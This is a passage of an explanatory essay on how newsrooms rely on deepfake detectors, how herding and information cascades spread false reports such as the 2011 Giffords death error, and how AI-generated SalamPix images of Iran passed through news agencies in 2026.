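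Trusting a detector too little does as much damage as trusting it too much if it lets the same number of fakes through. Which is the greater danger depends on how well people can spot fakes without help. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes research in which about 2,200 people rated 200 faces and identified the fakes only at chance level, while one algorithm was right about 97% of the time and another 79%. With such faces, someone who overrules the better algorithm on instinct will nearly always be wrong. People do better with videos, so they have more reason to trust their own judgment there.

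### A warning that viewers can see

Josephs and colleagues suspected that people ignore detectors partly because a line of text is easy to ignore, so they tried a different kind of alert, which they call a caricature. Software looks for flaws that suggest a face is fake and exaggerates them, so the face ripples and warps as the video plays. If it finds none, the video stays as it was.

The researchers first tested how well 913 participants could detect deepfakes under harder conditions. In the baseline test, people had unlimited time and half of the videos were fake. They caught 73% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 28% of the genuine videos. Each of four changes made people worse at detecting fakes: limiting the video to two seconds, making them count digits at the same time, compressing the video heavily, and cutting the share of fakes to 20%. Caricatures improved detection under all of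 these conditions.

In a second study, 298 people each judged 60 videos at their own pace. They gave an answer, saw either a caricature or a text such as "The model estimates that this video is FAKE", and then gave a final answer. Those who saw caricatures took the model's advice more often and were more accurate and more confident in their final answers. The advantage was largest for fakes that were moderately or very hard to spot.

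But the AI was always right, so the experiment shows how to reduce under-reliance without testing what happens to over-reliance. If the software raised a false alarm, it would distort a real person's face in a genuine video. A checker waiting for a witness to call might find that much harder to disregard than the word "FAKE", because the distortion looks like evidence rather than an opinion. A newsroom that wanted such alerts would first need to test how checkers respond to false alarms.

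### A detector that was right half the time

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, gave participants a lot of wrong advice. They recruited 400 Americans online, 390 of whom gave usable answers, and showed them images of faces, half of which were synthetic. Each participant judged 32 images with the help of one supposed AI system and 32 with another.

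The researchers wrote the verdicts themselves, without using AI, so that half of the "synthetic" verdicts and half of the "real" verdicts were wrong. They told participants that one system wrongly flagged 3% of real images and the other 30%, but both flagged half of the real images. Some participants had read about harm from deepfakes, such as fake kidnappings and cyberbullying.

| Supposed false-alarm rate | Followed "synthetic" verdicts | Followed "real" verdicts | Influence of the verdict |
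|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, no reading about harm | 59% | 67% | 26 points |
| 30%, no reading about harm | 53% | 74% | 27 points |
| 3%, after reading about harm | 57% | 70% | 27 points |
| 30%, after reading about harm | 63% | 72% | 35 points |

The last column is the difference between the other two. In the first row, participants called 59% of images synthetic when the AI called them synthetic, and 33% when it called them real. The AI's verdict therefore moved their answers by 26 percentage points, although it contained no information.

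The follow rates combine correct and incorrect verdicts, but they can still be used to calculate the minimum share of incorrect verdicts that people followed. In the second row, participants followed 74% of "real" verdicts, so even if they followed every correct one, they must have followed at least 48% of the incorrect ones. For "synthetic" verdicts in the same row, the minimum is 6%. The true figures are probably well above these minimums, because people can rarely tell such faces apart and so had little basis for following correct verdicts more often than incorrect ones.

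Among those who had not read about harm, news of frequent false alarms left the tool's overall influence at 26 or 27 points but shifted their response bias. They became less willing to accept a flag and more willing to accept a pass. Zhou and colleagues suggest that participants assumed a system with many false alarms would rarely miss a fake. That holds when a developer makes one detector more sensitive by lowering its threshold, but not across different products. FakeVLM, for instance, raised many false alarms and still missed a third of the fakes. A newsroom that tells its staff only about false alarms may therefore lead them to trust a pass too much.

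Readers of the stories about harm, by contrast, followed flags more often from the system with the higher supposed false-alarm rate. Worry may not explain this apparent preference for a cautious detector, because the two groups reported about the same level of perceived risk at the end of the experiment (4.78 and 4.90 on a seven-point scale).

Whether these participants relied on the AI too much also depends on the standard. Any reliance was excessive given the AI's actual performance, but in some cases they relied on it too little given what the researchers had told them. A system with a 3% false alarm rate that caught just 30% of fakes would be right in about 91% of its flags when half of the images were fake, yet participants followed fewer than 60% of the flags.

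Participants reported less trust in the systems than in other people, with averages of 3.75 out of 7 for the supposedly better system, 3.62 for the other, and 5.34 for people. Trust did not significantly predict whether they followed a system's verdict. So an editor can't assume that a detector has no influence in a newsroom just because people there talk about it sceptically.

### ChatGPT, fellow students and linguists

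A checker might weigh advice from a person differently from advice from a detector. Fu and Hanaki (2024) tested this in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* by asking students to estimate what percentage of a news article a human had written. The articles mixed human prose with text from GPT-2, an early language model. The students then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from another student and could revise their own. In an additional experiment, some received estimates from linguistics experts.

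The researchers measured how far each student moved towards the advice, much as Rosbach and colleagues did with the pathologists. The students gave their first answer moments before their second, rather than two weeks before as the pathologists did.

Students gave more weight to advice from ChatGPT and from experts than to advice from other students. Giving ChatGPT more weight was sensible, since its estimates were better and improved the students' final answers. When advice differed greatly from their first answer, students were more likely to use it but moved a smaller part of the way towards it, so people seem to notice a surprising answer and then hedge.

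Because an estimate of a percentage can be close or far off, the researchers distinguished good advice from poor advice rather than right from wrong. Students improved mainly when they gave weight to an accurate source. Relying on advice brought little benefit by itself.

Students initially relied less on the experts than students in the main experiment had relied on ChatGPT. The revised version of *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* reports the opposite for 2025, when students relied more on the experts than on ChatGPT under the same procedure. Fu and Hanaki think beliefs about AI detection had changed in the meantime. This is plausible, though each experiment had different students and other things may have changed too. If Fu and Hanaki are right, reliance on AI can change over time, so measuring it once is not enough. A newsroom's staff may rely heavily on a new detector,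 lose faith after a public mistake, and keep ignoring it after the developer has fixed the problem.

### What fact-checkers say about their tools

Professional fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine seem more disappointed with deepfake detectors than dependent on them. In interviews for *From Trust to Truth* (Solopova, 2025), several teams said that human analysts currently identified deepfakes better and faster than AI tools. VoxUkraine, a Ukrainian organisation, found that the tools were usually right when they flagged something, and that the main problem was that they missed fakes a person would easily catch. The tools also did much worse with screenshots than with original images, and worse with video than with pictures.

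The German broadcaster DW tested audio detectors thoroughly and considered them too unreliable for fact-checking. It had also helped develop a deepfake detection tool called Digger, but after three or four years it was still not satisfied with the tool and could not fully build it into its work. DW did think well of another tool, TrueMedia, especially for images, so it was not objecting to AI in general.

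One criticism from Ukrainian fact-checkers is particularly serious for a newsroom. They said the tools handled easy cases well, which people could have solved quickly anyway, but almost always failed in the difficult cases where they wanted help. Such a detector could have a good average score and still save very little work.

These are opinions, and the teams could not count the fakes that fooled both them and the software. People remember fakes that they spotted and the detector missed, but they have no such memory of fakes that nobody spotted, so "better and quicker" may overstate how well the humans performed. The interviews also predate the newest generators and detectors.

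If VoxUkraine's description is accurate, its fact-checkers should take a detector's flag seriously and give a pass little weight. But a checker who has seen a detector miss ten obvious fakes could easily start to ignore its flags as well, even though missed fakes are not evidence that its flags are wrong.

People may also distrust a detector because they don't know what its results are based on. In *Designing Deepfake Detection Systems*, Bezzaoui, Jarvers and colleagues (2025) found that practitioners in several sectors worried about "black-box" tools, whose users can't see how they reach an answer. Solopova recommends organizing fact-checkers' work so that AI tools don't bias them, and testing the tools with them before adoption.

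Professional judgement faces threats besides poor detectors. Niv Sadrolodabaee, a journalist at the Persian service of the Australian broadcaster SBS, was reporting on concerns about prisoners in Iran during the 2026 war. An internet blackout had made footage scarce. He found a video that appeared to show guards moving prisoners at Evin prison in Tehran, his home town. It looked like ordinary phone footage and suited his story perfectly. He says in SBS's *A massive reality check* that he almost used it.

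The video was fake. When the picture zoomed in, one person vanished and another walked strangely. According to the written article, Sadrolodabaee noticed this before he published. In the accompanying interview, he says that a former prisoner who knew Iran's prisons well warned him about the video hours after he had first seen it. By that account, a source's relevant knowledge helped more than a careful look at the picture.

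He does not mention using a detector. If he had run one and it had passed the video, the result would have confirmed what he already believed, which is when players of *Dungeons & Deepfakes* were most likely to rely too much on the tool. The former prisoner's warning might then have met more resistance. A correct flag could have saved hours if he had been willing to believe it about a video he badly needed.

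### An experiment still to be done

As of December 2026, no published controlled experiment appears to have combined working journalists, planted wrong results from a deepfake detector and a measured deadline. Existing studies each have some of these features.

| | Participants | Wrong advice | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dungeons & Deepfakes* | Journalists | Yes, in role-play | Part of the story |
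| Groh and colleagues | Public | Yes, the model's own errors | No |
| Josephs and colleagues | Public | No | Two-second viewing in one condition |
| Zhou and colleagues | Public | Yes, half of all verdicts | No |

A controlled experiment would randomly assign journalists to work with or without a detector, and with or without a deadline. They would all judge the same clips and have access to the same witnesses and archives.

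Recruiting enough journalists is an obstacle. Suppose a deadline raised the share of wrong results that journalists follow from 41% to 59%, the increase that Swaroop and colleagues found with puzzles. If 24 journalists with detectors each saw four wrong results, half of them against a deadline, there would be 48 judgements with a deadline and 48 without. Chance could easily produce a gap of ten points between groups of that size, and a real effect of 18 points would often go undetected. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 120 judgements in each group, or 60 journalists. The number would be higher in practice, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, and the groups without a detector would need journalists too. Showing each person more wrong results would reduce the number, but journalists would soon notice that the detector was bad.

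The researcher would also have to count the genuine clips that journalists hold back. Morgan always had the option to publish nothing. A player who chose it every time would never publish a fake that a detector had wrongly passed, but would also hold back every genuine clip it had correctly passed.

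## Herding: when many newsrooms repeat one error

A checker who doubts a detector's result can look at what other newsrooms have done with the same clip. If four of them are running it, that suggests the clip is real, but how strongly depends on why they ran it. Newsrooms herd when they follow others' decisions instead of their own evidence, and five reports produced this way may contain no more evidence than one.

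### Why five outlets might agree

Suppose five outlets report within half an hour that a government minister has died. If each outlet found out separately, for example one from the family and another from the hospital, they are agreeing independently, not herding, and their five reports are much stronger evidence than one.

The five outlets may instead have all spoken to officials who heard the same rumour. Then no outlet has copied a competitor, and each can truthfully say it has its own source, but all five are wrong if the rumour is false.

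An outlet may also copy earlier reports because they seem better than its own evidence. A reporter with a vague tip that the minister is alive sees two competitors announce the death and reasonably concludes that they probably know more. If every later outlet reasons this way, their reports add no new evidence, and the result is an information cascade.

Finally, an editor may doubt the story and run it anyway, because being the only one without it is more embarrassing than being wrong along with other newsrooms. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) contrasts his own theory with a theory of this kind by Scharfstein and Stein, in which people gain by convincing an employer that they are right.

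| Why the outlets agree | What the fifth report adds | What might have stopped the fifth outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | A lot | Strong evidence against the story |
| A common source | Very little | Asking the source how he knows |
| An information cascade | Nothing | One source better than a vague tip |
| Fear of being alone | Nothing | A competitor's retraction |

Informational cascades are hard to tell apart from other herds by watching what people do. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated them by having participants report their beliefs as well as make choices. Readers of five news sites see only what each newsroom chose to publish, without any report of what its journalists believed.

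### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a herd can make the wrong choice even if everyone in it reasons perfectly. In the paper's model, people decide one after another. Each has a private clue and can see what earlier people decided, but not their clues.

Suppose the minister is alive, but the newsrooms don't know this and at first consider death and survival equally likely. Each outlet has a clue that is right 70% of the time. The first outlet has only its own clue, so it follows it. The second can work out the first one's clue from its report. If its own clue agrees, it reports the same thing. If the clues conflict, they cancel out and it tosses a coin.

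| Clues of the first two outlets | Probability | What the outlets report |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | Both report that he is alive |
| First right, second wrong | 21% | Half the time both say alive, half the time they disagree |
| First wrong, second right | 21% | Half the time both say dead, half the time they disagree |
| Both wrong | 9% | Both report that he is dead |

Both outlets are therefore right 59.5% of the time (49% plus 10.5%) and both wrong 19.5% of the time (9% plus 10.5%). They disagree the other 21% of the time.

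Now suppose the first two outlets have both reported the death, and the third has a clue that the minister is alive. The chance of two death reports is 59.5% if he is dead and 19.5% if he is alive, so they make death about three times as likely as survival. The third outlet's clue only reduces those odds to 1.3 to 1, a 57% chance that he is dead, so the outlet reports the death even though its clue was correct.

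The fourth outlet knows that the third would have reported the death whatever clue it had, so it learns nothing from the third report. It is therefore in the same position as the third outlet, as is every later outlet. A hundred reports of the death would be only as informative as the first two.

If the first two outlets disagree, their clues cancel out and the third starts afresh. Sooner or later two in a row will agree and start a cascade. If p is the chance that a clue is right, then

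P(the cascade is right) = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

With p at 0.7 this is 75%, so about a quarter of long sequences end with everyone wrong.

| | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|
| One outlet using only its own clue | 30% |
| A late outlet that follows the others | 25% |
| The majority of five outlets that don't see each other's reports | 16% |

A late outlet does a little better by following earlier outlets than by relying on its own clue, but the public loses the benefit of having several newsrooms. If ten outlets used only their own clues, all ten would be wrong about six times in a million. In the model, where later outlets can follow earlier ones, all ten are wrong 19.5% of the time.

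Banerjee gives an extreme example with restaurants. A hundred people choose in turn between A and B, and general opinion slightly favours A. Ninety-nine of them have private information that B is better, but the one who prefers A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's choice, so she follows general opinion and also chooses A. The third person can't tell that she had reason to prefer B, and all hundred end up at A. If the second person had chosen B anyway, the rest would have followed her. She loses nothing by joining the herd, but doing so leaves the 98 people after her worse off.

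In both models, people see others' decisions but not the reasons for them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of research, explains that people who can also see each other's clues eventually settle on the right answer. A newsroom can share its clues by reporting what its claim is based on. If it writes "Two officials say the minister has died; neither has been to the hospital" instead of "The minister has died", competitors can judge how strong the evidence is.

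### Laboratory cascades, and what breaks them

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They secretly chose one of two urns. Two thirds of the balls in one urn were marked "a", and two thirds in the other were marked "b". Students took turns to draw a ball, look at it in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. They earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most rounds where the earlier guesses made it rational to ignore one's own ball.

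In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment, added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with others' reports, and also found substantial cascades. Rewarding agreement may make the experiment closer to a newsroom, where an editor has to explain why a competitor has a story and the paper doesn't. But students in these experiments know how reliable their clues are, whereas a reporter with an anonymous tip can only guess.

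Cascades are easy to break because they rest on little evidence. In the example, an outlet should trust its own clue if it is more than about 75% reliable, however many competitors have reported the death. Suppose the outlet reaches a hospital spokesman who is right 95% of the time and says the minister is alive. The odds then go from three to one that he is dead to about six to one that he is alive.

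New public information can also make later people consult their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even a public clue slightly weaker than one person's private clue can be enough. The possibility that the facts have changed can have the same effect. An injured person's condition may change within minutes, so an outlet has a reason to call the hospital again even if no competitor has retracted.

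The order in which people speak matters too. According to the 2021 survey, judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior so that the junior judges could not simply follow their elders. An editor who wants several opinions of a video could likewise ask the least experienced person first.

### The false report of Gabrielle Giffords's death

On 8 January 2011 a gunman shot Gabrielle Giffords, a member of Congress from Arizona, at a shopping centre in Tucson. The American public radio network NPR reported that she had died, and much of the national press repeated the report. She was in surgery at the time, and she survived.

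| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:01 p.m. | NPR announces the death in its newscast |
| 2:18 p.m. | A Fox News anchor says that NPR and one of his own sources report the death |
| 2:20 p.m. | CNN reports it, citing two unnamed government sources |
| By about 2:30 p.m. | All three cable news networks carry it in their on-screen headlines |
| About 2:35 p.m. | CNN begins reporting that officials at the scene say she is alive |

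NPR had two sources, both governmental and one of them in the county sheriff's department, according to its executive editor (Meyer 2011, *Editor's Note*). The local site This Is Tucson reports that the news director of a Phoenix radio station heard the news from the sheriff's department source, and an NPR correspondent at the Capitol heard it from a congressional source. Neither source is known to have been at the hospital. Meyer said in WNYC Studios' *The Rush to Report* that NPR's rules called for a senior editor to join such a decision, and that nobody brought one in.

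Several of the outlets that followed had little or no evidence of their own. Reuters cited NPR in a story that appeared on the front of Yahoo's news site, according to 6abc's account of the coverage. ABC did not report the death on its television broadcast but did so on its website for about ten minutes, based on other outlets' reports (Eggerton, *NPR Explains Erroneous Report of Giffords' Death*). *The journalistic scoop and its perils* (JimmyCsays, 2011) reports that the New York Times relied on NPR and CNN because its own reporters had not yet reached Tucson.

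So far this looks like a cascade. NPR was also what the 2021 survey calls a fashion leader, someone whom others believe to be better informed. It appeared to be the first national outlet to report the shooting itself, and competitors knew it probably had people nearby. In the model, even a small advantage of this kind makes everyone else follow immediately.

But other outlets say they had their own sources, which brings the total to nine when NPR's two are included. Fox's anchor mentioned one. CNN said it had two, although according to 6abc it first aired NPR's report and added moments later that it had confirmed the death. The Tucson television station KVOA told This Is Tucson that four independent sources had given its reporters the same wrong information.

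If each source independently had a 30% chance of being wrong, all nine would be wrong about twice in 100,000 cases. This exaggerates the coincidence a little, because outlets whose sources said she was alive may have held the story back, and we hear less about them. But the nine were very probably not independent. A rumour that spread among officials, or officials who had heard it on the news, would explain the agreement much better. Nobody has publicly traced where the error started, so we can't call the episode a pure cascade, but it was at least partly a case of many outlets unknowingly sharing a source.

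Fear of being the only newsroom without the story seems to have contributed as well. The former CBS anchor Dan Rather told 6abc's reporter that he probably would not have run NPR's report in the 1970s or 1980s, but probably would have in 2011. He called the pressure to match a competitor "immediate and almost crushing".

At the New York Times, the editor in charge had decided against reporting that Giffords had died. Outside the Beltway's *NYT Explains False Giffords Death Report* quotes the paper's public editor on what happened next. The reporter writing the story told the editor in charge that he had a few changes. She assumed they were small and approved them without reading them, and he put the death in the opening sentence as if the Times had established it. Less than ten minutes later, the paper removed the words "and killed". Readers saw another major newspaper confirm the death,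 although the only person there to weigh the evidence had judged it too weak.

### One witness against two officials

Soon after the broadcast, a friend who was sitting outside the operating room with Giffords's mother called Ted Robbins, NPR's Tucson correspondent, and told him that Giffords was alive. Robbins called NPR, which at first stood by its report of her death because it had two sources, according to MPR News' *More gaffes revealed in incorrect Giffords report* (2011). Robbins told This Is Tucson that NPR stopped reporting her death after he insisted that his source was an eyewitness.

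NPR first decided by counting sources, with two officials reporting that she had died and one friend reporting that she was alive. Suppose the officials were independent and each was right 70% of the time. Together, their reports make death 5.4 times as likely as survival. If the friend, who was outside the operating room, was right 95% of the time, his report makes survival 19 times as likely as death. Combining all three reports gives odds of 3.5 to 1 that she was alive. If the officials had heard the same rumour, they count as one source and the odds rise to about 8 to 1.

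Alicia Shepard, NPR's ombudsman at the time, later objected when Poynter (2011) credited NPR with seeking out sources. She thought NPR should have asked each source how they knew, which would have shown how reliable the sources were and whether they were repeating somebody else.

Other newsrooms corrected the story in the same way. The Arizona Daily Star removed its report when Giffords's spokesman said she was in surgery. ABC television reported the claim about 15 minutes after the other networks, alongside her communications director's statement that she was alive. The Associated Press was not satisfied that the reports were accurate and never reported her dead.

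The model predicts this part well. The newsrooms that repeated the error included some of the largest news organisations in the United States, but a few calls to people who knew the facts were enough to make them drop it within about half an hour. It is less encouraging that the calls came after publication.

### How quickly outlets copy each other

The most thorough measurements of copying come from France. For *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2020), Cagé, Hervé and Viaud collected everything that French news media published online in 2013, used software to group articles about the same event, and worked out who had published first. Other outlets reproduced a quarter of the stories in under four minutes. An earlier version of the study estimated that only 33% of online content was original.

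In four minutes, a reporter could call one source, if the source answered at once, but could not also write the article. Many of these stories, such as football results and official announcements, must have been harmless to repeat. The study measured copying, so it shows how fast a false report could spread but not how often one does. Some newsrooms may also have checked the text they copied.

Original articles tend to attract more readers than copied ones, which gives newsrooms some reason to do their own reporting. But the extra readers may come too late to influence an editor who has a competitor's story on the screen.

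The amount of copying also matters for AI assistants that look for published articles about a claim. An assistant that searched for news of Giffords at 2:25 p.m. would have found NPR, Fox, CNN and perhaps several websites in agreement. A summary that counted them as separate confirmations would have made a weak story look solid. To be useful, the assistant would have to trace each report to its source, which it couldn't do if the article named none. Comparing the texts is no longer a reliable way to spot a copy, because language models can reword an article in seconds.

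### When newsrooms share a detector

Newsrooms that never look at each other's work can still make the same mistake if they use the same software. Suppose five newsrooms each miss 10% of fakes. If their misses are independent, all five will miss the same fake only once in every 100,000 fakes. If they all rely on one detector's answer, all five will miss one fake in ten.

Buying five different detectors may help much less than buyers hope. Suppose 8% of fakes are so well made that each detector misses 90% of them, while each misses only 3% of the rest. Suppose also that the detectors' mistakes are independent within each of these two groups. Each detector then misses about 10% of fakes overall.

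| | How often all five newsrooms miss the same fake |
|---|---|
| Fully independent misses | 1 in 100,000 |
| Five detectors that struggle with the same hard fakes | 1 in 21 |
| One shared detector | 1 in 10 |

Real detectors seem to struggle with the same fakes. The 222 AI images that most detectors missed in the tests by Yu and colleagues are about three times as many as one would expect from independent mistakes, given the average miss rate for each type of detector. At least 18 of the 24 detectors missed each of those images, and only 16 of them are specialised, so at least two general-purpose AI models must also have missed each one.

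These tests used images, so they don't show how often language models make the same mistakes as each other about written claims. Retrieving the same false article would be an obvious cause of such shared mistakes.

Human checkers can make up for a shared detector if they work independently. Suppose each of the five newsrooms has a checker who catches half of the fakes the detector misses, by calling witnesses or finding the original file. Then all five newsrooms publish about one fake in 320. But if the other four see that the first has published and skip their own checks, all five publish one in 20. Automation bias and herding can reinforce each other. A checker who sees that the detector passed a clip and that a competitor published it may feel that two sources have confirmed it, even though the competitor relied on the same detector result.

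A false alarm from a shared detector could be harder to notice. If the detector flags a genuine video and five newsrooms drop it, no competitor publishes the video and prompts them to look again.

A detector can make the herd less accurate even if it is more reliable than any single newsroom's own evidence. Suppose its developer publishes a result before any newsroom has decided, and the result is right 72% of the time, compared with 70% for each newsroom's private clue. A newsroom whose clue disagrees should follow the detector, since it is slightly more reliable. Every later newsroom should do the same, so their decisions never reveal their clues. The whole herd is then wrong 28% of the time, compared with 25% without the detector. This is an example of the 1992 paper's general result that early, unreliable public information can leave some people worse off. A highly accurate detector would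 not do this harm, and one whose result came after the newsrooms had recorded their own judgements could add information to them.

Newsrooms could reduce the confusion by naming the detector they used. A reader who sees five fact-checks cite Hive will know to count its score as one piece of evidence.

### When following others makes sense

An outlet with no reporter at the scene has good reason to give weight to its competitors' reports. In the example, a late outlet is right 75% of the time if it follows them and 70% if it doesn't. The case for following is even stronger if the outlet has no clue of its own.

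People in experiments follow others too little for their own good. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments on the cascade model. When the best choice was to follow others against their own clue, most people got it wrong. On average, they abandoned their clue only when the odds that it was wrong were above two to one, but anything above even odds should have been enough. They earned 53% of the possible payoff in those situations, although the exact shortfall depends on how one estimates the payoffs.

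That stubbornness may help a newsroom's competitors who report later, though the newsroom gets no credit for it. If outlets in the example trusted their own clue whenever the evidence tied, instead of tossing a coin, two matching reports would always mean two matching clues. The share of herds that end up wrong would fall from 25% to about 16%.

An outlet may also have good reason to believe a competitor's report but wait to publish it. If it sees two competitors announce a death, and knows nothing else, there is a 25% chance that they are wrong. If waiting 15 minutes would settle the matter and cause a loss of 10 units, waiting is worthwhile whenever a false report would cause a loss of more than 40. The loss from a false report of a death is easily greater than that. Giffords's husband, Mark Kelly, was flying to Tucson with his daughters and his mother when they saw a false television report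 that she had died, and they believed it for 15 or 20 minutes.

When the news is an order to evacuate ahead of a fire, waiting to verify it is riskier than repeating an error. A needless warning is a nuisance, but a 15-minute delay may decide whether people get out. A local station that hears the order from two competitors should probably repeat it at once and call the fire service while the warning is on air.

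If every outlet waited for another to go first, nobody would report anything. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the best-informed person tends to act first, because that person loses least by deciding early. In news, the reward for a scoop weakens this tendency because it also tempts outlets that know very little to publish first.

An outlet that repeats another's report can name the source. The Star attributed its report of Giffords's death to CNN and NPR, so a careful editor elsewhere could see that it added no new evidence. The Times's opening sentence had no such attribution. Attribution keeps other newsrooms from counting one report twice, but it would have done little to help the family on the plane.

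## News agencies: shared trust and corrections

A newsroom takes a risk when it copies a competitor, but the fee it pays a news agency for pictures also covers checking them. Most newsrooms in the Tow Center's study added no checks of their own. Newsrooms have a practical reason to rely on the agency's checks, and in Germany they also have a legal reason.

### Checking the supplier instead of the picture

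DW has received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day since the start of 2026. ANP, the largest news agency in the Netherlands, handles about 60,000 a day from 129 partner agencies, according to Kaptur, a trade site for the picture industry. DW would need about 49 eight-hour shifts a day to look at each of its incoming pictures for ten seconds.

Agencies therefore vet a photographer or partner agency before taking them on, and afterwards treat whatever that supplier sends as already checked. The photographer vouches for the picture, the first agency for the photographer, a second agency for the first, and the newspaper for the second agency. Kaptur argues that this makes the system nearly foolproof in theory, because a fake would have to get past all of them.

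That is true only if each of them checks. If the last three just trust the first, they add no more protection than extra newsrooms that all rely on one detector.

Too many pictures arrive for anyone to check them all, but a newsroom only has to check the ones it publishes. *Image Market* (Bauernschmitt, 2026), a survey of the German picture trade from Hochschule Hannover, asked publications how many pictures they run in a year. Half of the 199 that answered ran 500 or fewer, and the largest figure was 400,000, or about 1,100 a day. Many of these publications are magazines or advertising, so the typical news site runs more than the typical respondent. Still, a daily paper that used 100 agency pictures a day would need less than two hours to spend a full minute checking each one.

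### Agency privilege

German media are legally required to check news for truth, content and origin before distributing it, with the care that the circumstances require (quoted in media law notes from Universität Greifswald, 2026). The courts have settled how much care agency reports require through a rule known as agency privilege. A publisher that runs material from a recognised agency, such as dpa or Reuters, without verifying it is not liable if it turns out to be false, as long as the publisher took ordinary care.

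Kaptur explains that no statute contains this privilege. Judges developed it over about fifty years, on the grounds that newspapers couldn't report fully and quickly if they had to verify everything themselves. But a publisher loses the protection once it has concrete reasons to doubt a report, and it must act fast when the agency issues a correction. It must also take more care when a report could seriously damage someone's reputation.

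*Constitutional Court Discusses News Agencies' Duty of Care* (Scheuer, 2003) describes a case from the 2002 German election campaign. A news agency had distributed an interview in which an image consultant claimed that the Chancellor dyed his hair. The agency had not tried to substantiate the claim, and the courts did not accept that the news was too urgent to wait. The agency argued that it didn't have to meet such high standards of care. The courts disagreed, partly because some media pass on agency reports without editing them.

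Under the two rules, a client may check less because the agency must check as much as anyone. But an agency that redistributes a partner's pictures may itself be relying on the partner's checks, and then the client is trusting a check that nobody has made.

### The route of the SalamPix pictures

In early 2026 several European newsrooms published fake pictures of Iran that came from an Iranian agency called SalamPix. SalamPix had supplied them to Abaca Press, an established French agency, which passed them on to other agencies' picture databases.

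| Stage | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Source | SalamPix | SalamPix |
| First distributor | Abaca Press | Abaca Press |
| National agencies | ANP | dpa Picture Alliance, ddp, Imago |
| Publishers | RTL Nieuws | Der Spiegel and many others |

The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* lists Die Zeit, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern, Welt, taz and the broadcasters WDR, Deutschlandfunk and DW among the affected outlets. Three German databases got the same picture from Abaca Press, so an editor who found it in all three might have been reassured even though they shared one source.

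One of the pictures supposedly showed an Iranian aircraft carrier from above, and another showed Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba. DW describes two that it examined itself. The first shows a street in Tehran after a missile strike, with yellow cars in front and smoke behind the buildings. The writing on a wall and on one of the cars is not in any language, and the windows bulge. The second shows a gunman in black and is captioned as security forces firing on demonstrators on 8 January 2026. His shoes don't match, and part of his right hand is missing.

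People can find flaws like these by enlarging a picture and looking at it for a few more seconds. DW's fact-checkers had the advantage of already knowing the pictures were suspect. Even so, the pictures were far easier to expose than the Evin prison clip, and probably nobody between Tehran and the reader had looked at them closely.

It is only partly clear who made the fakes. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Iranian regime, without labelling their source. That could explain a picture of an impressive aircraft carrier, but it is a less obvious explanation for one of security forces shooting at protesters, which makes the regime look bad. Abaca's chief executive, Jean-Michel Psaila, acknowledged that SalamPix had worked sloppily, The Decoder reports.

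The problem may predate the war. DW went through earlier SalamPix pictures and found one, supposedly of a protest in Mahabad in November 2022, with wooden-looking fingers and a distorted face. If SalamPix distributed it at the time, it went unnoticed for more than three years.

Clients could at least have seen where the pictures came from. The credit on Der Spiegel's picture of the aircraft carrier lists SalamPix, Abaca Press and picture alliance, in that order. An editor who read the credit would have known that dpa's photographers had not taken the picture.

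### How the agencies found out

Belga, the Belgian news agency, was the first to doubt the pictures and alerted ANP. ANP examined the pictures' metadata, ran forensic checks and found several signs that they were not authentic. It then removed about 1,000 Iran-related pictures at once, Kaptur reports.

ANP warned RTL Nieuws, which had used three of the pictures on its website and in its app. RTL took them down and published an explanation of which ones it had removed and why. Der Spiegel then asked a German forensics company, Neuramancer, to analyse five suspicious pictures. The company classified three as probably AI-generated, including those of the aircraft carrier and the two Khameneis. It found traces of the image generator Flux 2 in a fourth, which showed an explosion in Tehran. It found nothing suspicious in the fifth, which showed Iranian schoolgirls.

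dpa Picture Alliance, Imago and ddp blocked SalamPix after ANP had. Many agencies also sent out kill notices. A kill notice is an agency's instruction to its clients to stop using an item and remove it wherever they have published it. DW searched its own coverage after the first reports about SalamPix had appeared, removed every picture from the agency and added a correction to each article it had changed.

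The accounts by DW, Kaptur and The Decoder don't mention anyone running an AI detector before the pictures appeared. The forensic checks they describe all came after Belga raised its doubts. On this evidence, the affair was not a case of automation bias, because there was apparently no tool to defer to. The agency's name gave the pictures the credibility that a detector's pass might have given them, and its miss rate was also unknown.

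### What a detector could have added

Scanning every picture would have overwhelmed the staff. Even the best detector that Yu and colleagues tested flagged 1.6% of genuine photographs. At that rate, 140,000 pictures a day would produce about 2,200 false alarms, which would take some 23 shifts to resolve at five minutes each.

A detector might work better for testing suppliers, since agencies already decide which suppliers to trust. An agency could use the same detector, which also caught 60% of fakes, to scan 100 pictures from each supplier, then investigate any supplier with at least five flagged pictures.

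| Partner | Expected flags in 100 pictures | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Sends only genuine pictures | 1.6 | 2% |
| One picture in ten is fake | 7.4 | 87% |

With 129 partners, the agency would wrongly suspect about three honest ones, which it could clear by asking for their original files. The figures are reliable only if the detector's mistakes are independent. A partner whose photographers all edit with the same software might trigger many false alarms. A partner that slips in a single fake a month would also go undetected.

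Blocking a whole supplier can remove genuine pictures along with the fakes. The picture of the schoolgirls may be genuine, and so may many of the thousand that ANP removed. But the main evidence for any of them had been SalamPix's reputation, and without it an editor had little basis for telling which were real. Honest photographers who contributed to SalamPix also lost their outlet because of somebody else's fakes.

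### Earlier withdrawals

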